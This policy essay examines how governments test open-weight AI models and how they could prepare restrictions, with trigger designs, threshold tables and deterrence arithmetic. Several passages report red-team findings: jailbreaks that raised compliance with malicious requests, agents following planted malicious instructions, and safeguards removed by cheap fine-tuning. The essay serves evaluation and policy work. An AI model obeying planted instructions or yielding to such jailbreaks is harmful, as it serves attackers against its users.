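A government could test open-weight models for years, never restrict one, and still have good reason to go on testing. The results might help other officials decide which software to buy or which networks to repair. Developers might hold back dangerous models because they fear a restriction. The government would also gain staff and methods that make later action easier, one of the benefits NTIA expected from monitoring. Never restricting open models is the right result if they never become dangerous enough to justify it, or if other measures deal with the danger better.

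### What official tests have found

CAISI, the US testing office, and AISI, its British counterpart, have both published tests of leading open models.

| Open model | Tester | Published | Comparison with leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months behind overall |
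| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July 2026 | Level with a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model on cyber tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks |
| Kimi K3 | Both | July 2026 | Far behind on cyber tasks, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

CAISI usually downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers. To turn many test scores into one measure, it borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

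1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then estimates when the leading US models had the open model's current ability. On its scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

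The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro only about two months behind the best American models. CAISI committed to a set of tests before it knew the results, and two of them used questions that were not public. An official who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought there was a quarter as much time to make policy as CAISI's results suggested.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards as well as skill. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on Chrome browser flaws, with no malicious purpose stated.

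UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on 41 tasks of the same browser-attack type, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. These scores include credit for partial progress. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

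### Where the results went

A test can be valuable even if nobody restricts the model. Suppose a hospital group could repair its network early for $3 million, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the next open model will let criminals break in and do $10 million of damage. Without a test, the expected damage is $2 million, so the group does not pay for the repair. If the group can learn from a reliable test, in time to act, whether the model has this ability, it makes the repair only when it needs to. Its expected cost falls to $0.6 million, an average saving of $1.4 million.

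AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and it pointed readers to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on basic security and AI-assisted defence. The centre had given that advice before AISI published its measurement, so the measurement supported the advice but did not cause it.

In the United States, Congress has made the clearest public use of a test of open models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China cited the government's ranking of Zhipu's model when they recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems. The committees also received classified briefings, and other officials may have used test results in ways the public can't see.

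CAISI's test results have a formal way to influence federal purchases. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that the government is about to buy, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. The agreement does not show that test results have influenced any purchase. The Federal Register's website was still using Qwen a year after CAISI published security warnings about DeepSeek's models. This is only weak evidence that agencies ignored the warnings, because they concerned a different developer.

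Other monitoring has led to practical advice. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which recommends ways to reduce the impact of unauthorised distillation. This advice protects American developers from copying, but it does not protect a hospital from someone who misuses the resulting model.

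The link is harder to find for biosecurity. In July 2025, before CAISI published any of the tests in the table, the White House called for federally funded laboratories to use DNA suppliers that screen their customers. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 would also have helped little in designing such screening, because it measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

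Monitoring can in principle inform other decisions, and there is some evidence that it does in practice. But in most of the public evidence, officials cite tests to support measures that they or others had already proposed, and a test adds little to a decision it could not have changed.

### How a test can reassure people wrongly

Test results can also make people less careful. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). He also called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, so he was not telling people to relax. But how far a model trails is a poor measure of how safe it is. If the best closed model can attack a power grid, an open model eight months behind may be able to do so eight months later, while still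 trailing the best closed model.

More worryingly, the same evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Readers who remembered only who was ahead would have missed these results, which mattered most to a company using the model.

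Official tests may also underestimate what an attacker could achieve. CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with their built-in safeguards removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, because its staff did not try to get the best performance from them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, in tests on the security company's own machines, K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. This is consistent with the joint government test, which found K3 weaker than the best closed models but still able to attack a small, poorly defended network.

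An average score is also less reassuring when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent and the failures don't alert anyone. The simulated network had no defenders, but those on a real network might notice the failed attempts.

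Even a good test misses some dangerous models. Suppose 20 of the next 100 open models are dangerous, and officials' tests catch 12 of them while wrongly flagging 4 of the 80 harmless ones. Then 84 models pass, and 8 of those, nearly one in ten, are dangerous. A model that passes is about half as likely to be dangerous as one that hasn't been tested. That is useful to know, but it becomes harmful if a software company hears that a model passed and delays repairing its own software.

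### When fear of a restriction stops a developer

Monitoring might also make restrictions unnecessary. If developers expect the government to restrict dangerous models, they may not publish any, and the government will have none to restrict. The absence of restrictions therefore doesn't show how much, if at all, monitoring deters developers.

Let q be the chance that the government acts if a developer publishes a model, L the loss this would cause the developer, and G the developer's gain from publishing. A developer that considers nothing else will hold back if

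q × L > G

If G is 10 and L is 40, q must be greater than 0.25, which means the developer has to believe that the government would act against more than one in four such releases.

Known US policy does not support such a high figure. The government has not restricted any open-weight model because of misuse since NTIA gave its advice. Suppose a developer counts 20 comparable releases since then, none of them restricted. A standard rule of thumb for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened is to add one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. L would then have to exceed 220 to outweigh a gain of 10. The August framework probably lowered q further, since it leaves out open models.

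The past may be a bad guide for a developer with an unusually dangerous model. Anthropic faced no restriction on foreign users of its models until three days after it released Fable 5. An American company about to publish weights with similar capabilities might reasonably estimate q at well above 4.5 per cent, especially if it knew that officials had tested the model and were alarmed.

To deter publication, the threat also has to depend on whether the developer publishes. In July 2026 Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation, and Moonshot published K3's weights six days later. Keeping the weights private would not have removed the accusation that Moonshot had copied an American model, so the publication does not show that deterrence failed. The condition should therefore use the difference that publishing makes to the probability of government action. The developer holds back if (q₁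 − q₀) × L > G, where q₁ is that probability after publication and q₀ is the probability without it. For a sanction that punishes distillation, q₁ and q₀ may be almost equal, and then even a very large loss might not stop publication.

The best evidence for deterrence comes from China, where Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot grew more cautious after Beijing proposed export controls but before it had refused any licences. The companies may have had other reasons, but all three depend on Beijing's goodwill, so q and L were probably both high. They were also responding to a drafted rule with numerical thresholds, which is much more than monitoring.

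### Reputation, liability and customers

Developers also have reasons to hold back that don't depend on the government. If publication would also bring an expected loss of R from bad publicity, lawsuits and departing customers, the developer holds back when q × L + R > G. With R at 6 and the other figures unchanged, q only has to exceed 0.1. If R is more than 10, the developer holds back even if the government never acts.

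R is likely to be larger for some companies than for others. OpenAI sells closed models to businesses that care about safety, so it could lose some of those customers after a disaster with one of its open models. A small company known only for its open models has less other business to lose. Liability adds little to R when nobody can identify the model an attacker used. Customers may even push companies to publish weights, since Z.ai found that it had to do so to get people to use its models.

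A weak threat may also lead a developer to test more carefully without stopping it from publishing. Suppose two more weeks of testing would lower the developer's payoff by 1 and reduce q from 0.10 to 0.05, because officials are less likely to act against a company that took care. With L at 40, the expected loss falls from 4 to 2, so the delay is worthwhile. The developer then publishes, because the remaining expected loss of 2 is far smaller than the gain of 10.

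### OpenAI waits, Meta mixes and Z.ai delays

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay to the open-weight model the company had planned to publish the following week. He said OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI trained versions of the model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a malicious user might. According to Zhang, the company concluded that publishing it could add new biological capabilities.

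OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August anyway, after a delay of less than four weeks. The tests informed that decision. OpenAI expected the release to add little, and even the specially trained version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold.

Fear of government restriction probably does not explain the delay. While OpenAI waited, the White House published an action plan that praised open models and left developers to decide whether to release them, so q was probably close to zero. Concern about OpenAI's reputation and sincere worry about irreversible harm are more plausible explanations. An outsider might also suspect that OpenAI wanted time to improve its model, because Moonshot released Kimi K2 that same July, but this is an inference from timing, and OpenAI's testing is documented.

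Meta's motives are harder to determine. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In 2026 the company sold access to its closed model Muse Spark 1.1, published the weights of Muse Glimmer, and planned to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2. These decisions are consistent with Zuckerberg's statement, but Meta may also have made them to earn money from one model and attract developers with another.

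Fear of copying may also have motivated Meta. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the leading laboratories' refusal to publish even their older models partly to fear of distillation, but that claim is about the industry and isn't evidence of what Meta's managers thought.

Meta's plans are poor evidence that US policy deters companies from publishing open models. Meta still intended to publish Muse Spark 1.2 after the security incident involving version 1.1. The August framework excluded open models, which gave Meta a small reason to publish and no reason to hold back.

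On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time to evaluate the model's safety with selected security partners and then published the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. The US government had already put Z.ai on its Entity List, so it could no longer use one of its main threats against the company. Z.ai may have been thinking of Beijing, its reputation or the safety of its users.

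The delay added roughly a tenth to the four to seven months of lead time that AISI had measured for defenders. But it did not stop the capability from becoming available, since GLM-5.3 is probably the model that an American developer compared to Mythos Preview in September. OpenAI and Z.ai both waited, tested and published. A small threat of restriction could explain this, but so could concern for their reputations without any such threat.

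### Do tests make later action cheaper?

Testing has become faster. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released the model. The joint assessment of K3 took seven days from Moonshot's announcement and was ready before anyone could download the weights. To work that quickly, the testers ran a narrower test and based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. Still, a government that can get a rough answer in a week has most of a four-month window left to act.

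Commerce based its June directive to Anthropic on a government assessment, which suggests that the experience gained from monitoring can support a restriction. Without people who could assess a jailbreak, the government would have had to rely on the companies involved. Outsiders still can't check whether the government's assessment was right.

In the earlier calculation, a prepared instrument reduced C, the cost of acting. Testers mainly improve the estimate of p, the probability of harm. They can also reduce C a little, because companies find it harder to fight a restriction backed by good tests. But testers cannot draft an export rule, rebuild a start-up's product around another model or prevent a quarrel with Beijing, and those parts of C may grow faster than the testers' skills.

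Monitoring bodies can also lose skills. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, has lost staff and stopped publishing its research, and the Associated Press reported that in August Congress began asking why. It also quoted Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the six-step method for assessing marginal risk, who warned that tests that check only an AI agent's final answer can miss serious mistakes along the way. A centre that loses staff while models change may become less prepared each year, even if it keeps monitoring.

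Some testing methods remain useful after the people who made them have left. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it developed with the centre, made up of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. The release came about 20 months after the two announced their partnership, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tried the test on roughly 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use. A future government could use the test to assess an open model within days, although it would still have to decide what score was too dangerous.

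### Telling justified inaction from failure

A government that never restricts an open model may have made the right decision each time. The results of the largest trial of AI help with laboratory biology were compatible with no effect, and the best open models still trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks. Banning a model also makes little sense if software companies can fix the flaws it finds in their products for less than the ban would cost everyone else.

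Measures taken after release, often called downstream measures, have to match the risk. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes how DoorDash treats everything a Chinese model produces as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model's files. This protects DoorDash from a faulty or sabotaged model, but it doesn't protect a bank from a criminal who uses the same model to attack it. The measures that address that risk are the bank's own defences and faster repair of the software it uses.

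An outsider judging whether inaction was justified needs to know what level of danger the government had said would require a response, whether its tests could have detected that level, and what officials did when a model reached it. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Threshold published in advance? | Test result | What officials did | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Below the threshold, on a test able to detect the danger | Nothing | Justified inaction |
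| Yes | Below the threshold, on a weak test | Nothing | Unknown |
| Yes | Above the threshold | Used another measure that reduced the risk enough | Justified inaction |
| Yes | Above the threshold, after copies had spread | Explained why a restriction would no longer help enough | Perhaps right on the day, but too late |
| Yes | Above the threshold, while a restriction would still do more good than harm | Nothing effective | Failed trigger |
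| No | Any | Nothing | Open to endless argument |

Most US decisions about open-weight models belong in the last row. With Kimi K3, for example, someone who chooses a threshold after seeing the test results can call the government's inaction either a success or a failure. If the government had announced in January 2026 that it would respond to any open model that completed the simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts, K3 would have crossed the threshold in July. If the threshold had been success in half the attempts, K3 would have fallen well short. It also would not have met a threshold of running any code on the target in the browser tests, where it scored zero out of 41.

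A published threshold would still leave some uncertainty, because ten attempts are very few. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. So a useful threshold would also specify how many attempts testers must make and how they should treat a borderline result. The government would have to revise the threshold as defences improved, but it could publish the revision and its reasons before testing the next model.

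OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss is easier to assess than the government's inaction on K3, because OpenAI published its risk categories before testing the model. A critic can argue that OpenAI set the threshold too high or tested the model badly, but can't reasonably accuse it of inventing the threshold afterwards to excuse the release. Governments can't simply adopt companies' thresholds, because they also have to consider harm to people who never chose to use the model.

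Nobody has yet set such thresholds specifically for open weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The two organisations argue that the thresholds should be lower than for closed models, because a developer cannot add monitoring or withdraw access after releasing the weights. They also consider how well society could withstand misuse. Under that approach, a government could reasonably leave a model unrestricted if its country's banks and hospitals had repaired their systems, and restrict the same model if they had not. However, it would need evidence that the repairs had been made.

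## What would make the response credible

Publishing a threshold lets outsiders judge a government afterwards, but it doesn't give officials the means or a reason to act. Commerce needed only a letter to stop one company in June 2026. A government has much less room to improvise with open weights, so it has to do more of the work beforehand.

A prepared government has taken five steps, each of which removes a different obstacle. It has published its thresholds, named an official who must decide by a deadline, drafted the order, made arrangements with hosting platforms and cloud providers, and secured funding that does not depend on a crisis.

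### What to have ready

Published thresholds shorten the argument over what the evidence means. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. A government could base its yellow line on what closed models can do, since open models will soon be able to do the same. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* suggests judging a model by how close its dangerous capabilities are to the frontier, not simply by whether its weights are open. That is a good way to choose which models to test but would make a poor red line, because the amount of damage a bank can survive doesn't change as the frontier moves.

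Naming one official and setting a deadline keeps a decision from stalling between departments. Commerce's export-control bureau issued the November rule on chips in overseas data centres, but said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Even if departments still disagree, a deadline gives one of them a reason to take the dispute to the president while the weights are still private.

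Drafting an order in advance saves time. Commerce dropped the Biden administration's export rule in May 2025 and replaced it about eighteen months later. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes this as discarding a working rule before having a replacement. Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips rented time on them in other countries. A delay of eighteen months would be more than four times as long as a four-month runway. Some of the delay came from disagreement, though, and having a draft ready would not have shortened that part.

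The November rule also removed the licence requirement for the weights of closed models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce had never enforced the requirement, which excluded published weights, but it was the closest thing the government had to a drafted control on them. It had also settled some awkward details. For example, WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning counted towards the threshold for computing operations.

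An order restricting open weights would have to settle which uses and versions of a model it covers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company running one on its own servers, a version improved by a US start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. If officials first take up these questions after a model has crossed a threshold, they will probably not settle them in time.

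The order also needs a legal basis. Cremean (2026) finds that the 2018 export-control statute expanded the government's authority over catch-all controls, which depend on who will use an item and for what purpose. But Just Security points out that export controls do little about misuse at home. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the authority to constrain dangerous AI has to come from Congress, and that an agency must be fast as well as flexible. Even a clear statute might fail in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still regard a limit on open release as a prior restraint.

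The office needs steady funding to keep people who can do this work. If it gets money only after an attack, it will have to recruit when it should be advising. Congress could fund it for several years at a time, although a later Congress could cancel the money. Fees from developers would be less exposed to budget disputes, but the office would then depend on the companies whose models it tests.

### Between publishing and withholding

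Officials may hesitate to restrict a model if the only alternative to doing nothing is a ban. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes steps in between. Government safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and document the tests for them. Most models would remain open. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without access to the weights. The centre accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them. It does not ask developers to withdraw models that are already out.

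Tiers make a restriction less harmful by letting research continue, which partly answers NTIA's worry that a ban would cut off the evidence. But if one researcher with verified access leaks the weights, they become public. A sandbox avoids this risk but rules out some research that needs the weights themselves.

The proposal also leaves much to developers, who don't agree about what is dangerous. The centre gives the example of Anthropic, which flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 with minimal constraints, and it did better than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. The benchmarks did not measure the dangers Anthropic had tested for, so R1 may have been safer than this comparison suggests. But a capability will still spread if even one company that has it ignores the tiers. The centre warns that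 waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, but its tiers would bind a reluctant developer only if a government gave them legal force.

### Hosts, clouds and private copies

MacCarthy would have the government supply that force by banning any model that fails a safety review and making Hugging Face and the large cloud companies enforce the ban. The ban would work much faster if the government had already agreed with these companies on whom to contact, how many hours they have to remove a model, and how to recognise it. A host can identify an exact copy by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file, but altered copies are harder to recognise because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Hosts would therefore need a way to recognise fine-tuned and compressed versions, and they would sometimes remove the wrong model.

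The usual objection is that published weights spread beyond any host. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says people share them globally within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns even though some criminals keep them. The comparison is imperfect because police can seize a gun, but people can easily copy a file. Still, the largest open models are so hard to run that many people who have the file need to rent a machine.

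A ban on hosting therefore prevents a larger share of misuse when the model is large. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who would misuse a very large model rent computing power from companies within the government's reach, and half of these renters give up when the companies refuse. The ban then prevents 30 per cent of the misuse. If the model runs on a laptop, only 10 per cent of the people who would misuse it rent, and half of the renters again give up, the ban prevents 5 per cent.

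*The Open-Weight Paradox* also warns that restrictions could push people towards places where nobody is watching. It cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Breaking an office rule about chatbots is very different from breaking a federal ban, so this is weak evidence about hosts and attackers. The paper's suggestion that the government offer legitimate users cheap access in a monitored cloud is still useful, because fewer of them would then have a reason to look elsewhere.

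Khawam holds that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, a position between Peng's and MacCarthy's. Plausible chokepoints include data centres and American developers that have not yet published their models.

The November chip rule suggests how Washington might reach data centres abroad, the gap MacCarthy concedes. The rule binds companies that hold advanced chips after export, including foreign data-centre operators. In principle, a later rule could require those companies to refuse to run a listed model. That would go further than the present rule, which concerns customers, not software, and even the present rule may exceed Commerce's powers. WilmerHale points out that Commerce had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. A condition on American chips would also miss data centres that use Huawei's.

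### Three designs for a trigger

A government that has made these preparations still has to choose how a crossed threshold leads to a restriction.

A *discretionary trigger* allows officials to restrict a model when they judge it necessary but does not require them to act. Commerce's June letter was an example, and NTIA's template works similarly.

Under a *duty to decide*, a named official must respond by a deadline once a model crosses the threshold. She can restrict the model, choose another measure or allow the release, but she has to publish her reasons.

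An *automatic restriction* starts as soon as the threshold is crossed. It lapses after a fixed period unless an official renews it and explains why.

An imagined case shows how they differ. An American company plans to publish a model's weights on 1 April 2027. On 1 March, government testers report that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 14 of 40 attempts. The published threshold is 10 successes, and the best model already available for download had 2. The company replies that the simulated network had no defenders, and that closed models can already do as well.

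With a discretionary trigger, Commerce could send a letter that afternoon. If officials are alarmed and agree with each other, this trigger works as well as any other design. But they might instead find the company's reply reasonable and ask for another test, this time with defenders. If the results arrive three weeks later and are mixed, and one department objects to a restriction, the company could publish on 1 April. No official would have to defend the release, because none of them would have decided to allow it.

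Under a duty to decide, the official has 21 days, until 22 March, to make a decision, and the company must withhold the weights until then. She may still allow the release, perhaps because banks and hospitals have shown that they repaired the flaws the model exploits, or she may allow only verified access. In either case, Congress and the public can check her reasons against what happens later. If she misses the deadline, a court could order her to decide, but probably not before April. The law would therefore have to specify what happens in the meantime, for example that the company must keep withholding the weights until she decides.

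With an automatic restriction, the company cannot publish for 90 days, until 30 May. It had not planned to publish before April, so the restriction delays publication by 59 days. During that time, testers can repeat the experiment and software companies can repair their products. This delay happens even if the government can't agree on anything, but anyone who wants a longer restriction has to persuade the official to renew it.

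| | Discretionary trigger | Duty to decide | Automatic restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | Company publishes on 1 April | Official breaks the law, and the hold continues if the law provides for it | Company may publish on 30 May |
| Who has to give reasons | Nobody | The official, whatever she decides | The official, if she renews |
| Main weakness | Delay, or a decision based on a grudge | Poor reasons delivered on time | A bad threshold stops harmless models |

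None of these designs could have stopped a Chinese company from putting the same weights online on 1 March. The automatic restriction would at least have required American hosts to refuse the model from the first day, whereas a 21-day decision would have given customers three weeks to build on it.

All three designs also assume that the government can test a model before its release. In the United States, the government still needs the developer's consent to do this. China, by contrast, paired its draft export catalogue with a duty to register exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

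The automatic restriction should deter developers most, because they don't have to guess whether officials will act. It also makes any error in the threshold more harmful.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a 90-day hold on a model that is ready for release means losing 3 units of benefit from its use, whether or not the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the hold prevents 20 units of harm, because defenders use the time. Automatic holds are then worthwhile if more than 15 per cent of alarms are genuine.

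Suppose the tests catch 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 200 of the next 1,000 models are dangerous, the tests flag 120 of them and 40 harmless ones, so three-quarters of the alarms are genuine. If only 10 are dangerous, they flag 6 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 11 per cent of the alarms are.

An official who has a duty to decide can clear some of the flagged models after 21 days, at a loss of 0.7 each. The table gives the net gain over 1,000 models. In the middle column, she clears half the false alarms and continues to hold every dangerous model. In the last column, she clears half the false alarms and half the dangerous models at random, and the 21-day hold on a dangerous model that she clears prevents no harm.

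| Dangerous models per 1,000 | Automatic 90-day hold | Good review | Coin-toss review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,920 | 1,966 | 904 |
| 10 | −48 | 9.5 | −44 |

Automatic holds do almost as well as a good review, and far better than a bad one, when dangerous models are common. If such models are rare, only a good review helps, and only slightly. These figures are invented, but they suggest using automatic restrictions only for a few severe dangers with reliable tests and, for the rest, requiring governments to decide whether to restrict a model, with a short hold. The case for automatic restrictions would be strongest for biological weapons if there were a reliable test, but nobody has one yet.

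### Thresholds that measure the wrong thing

Early thresholds are likely to be wrong in ways that better statistics can't fix. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the most dangerous modifications take almost no computing. In one experiment, researchers compromised the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A rule based on training compute would classify the model the same way before and after the fine-tuning.

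Thresholds based on dangerous skills have a similar problem, because experts look for the danger in different kinds of system. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND, a research organisation, focused on general-purpose language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. A government that relied on only one report might write a threshold that missed the other kind of system.

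Officials have to be able to revise thresholds, which means they can also weaken them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for the change, since a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. But a developer's pledge is most useful when rivals are close, and Anthropic could drop this one without anyone else's approval.

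A statute can make it harder for a government to raise a threshold to let a particular model through. It could require officials to publish any new threshold 60 days before it takes effect, and to judge a model already under test by the old one. Officials could still correct a mistaken threshold. Congress could repeal the statute, but it would have to vote in public.

### Powers that outlast their purpose

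A government that prepares a power also makes it available to a successor who may misuse it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic appeared in the Federal Register. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies and their customers would suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight.

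Published thresholds and written reasons give officials less room to act on a grudge than such a letter does. But an official who dislikes a company can still test its models first and most thoroughly. Testing every model above a certain size in order of release would help, though it would require a larger office and more work from developers.

Some of the damage would occur even if officials never used the power. A small developer whose harmless model might score near the threshold could decide not to publish because it can't pay for lawyers or wait 90 days. The large companies that the rule was meant for could easily do both. According to Just Security, export controls on open models would have a broader effect of this kind, since developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. It argues for judging models one by one instead.

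Old rules can also work against their own purpose. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that regulations intended to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk of them. Congress could guard against this by making the whole power expire after perhaps five years and requiring a review before renewal. But opponents could then end the power by blocking the vote whenever it came up for renewal, which might be a few months before the first model that warranted its use.
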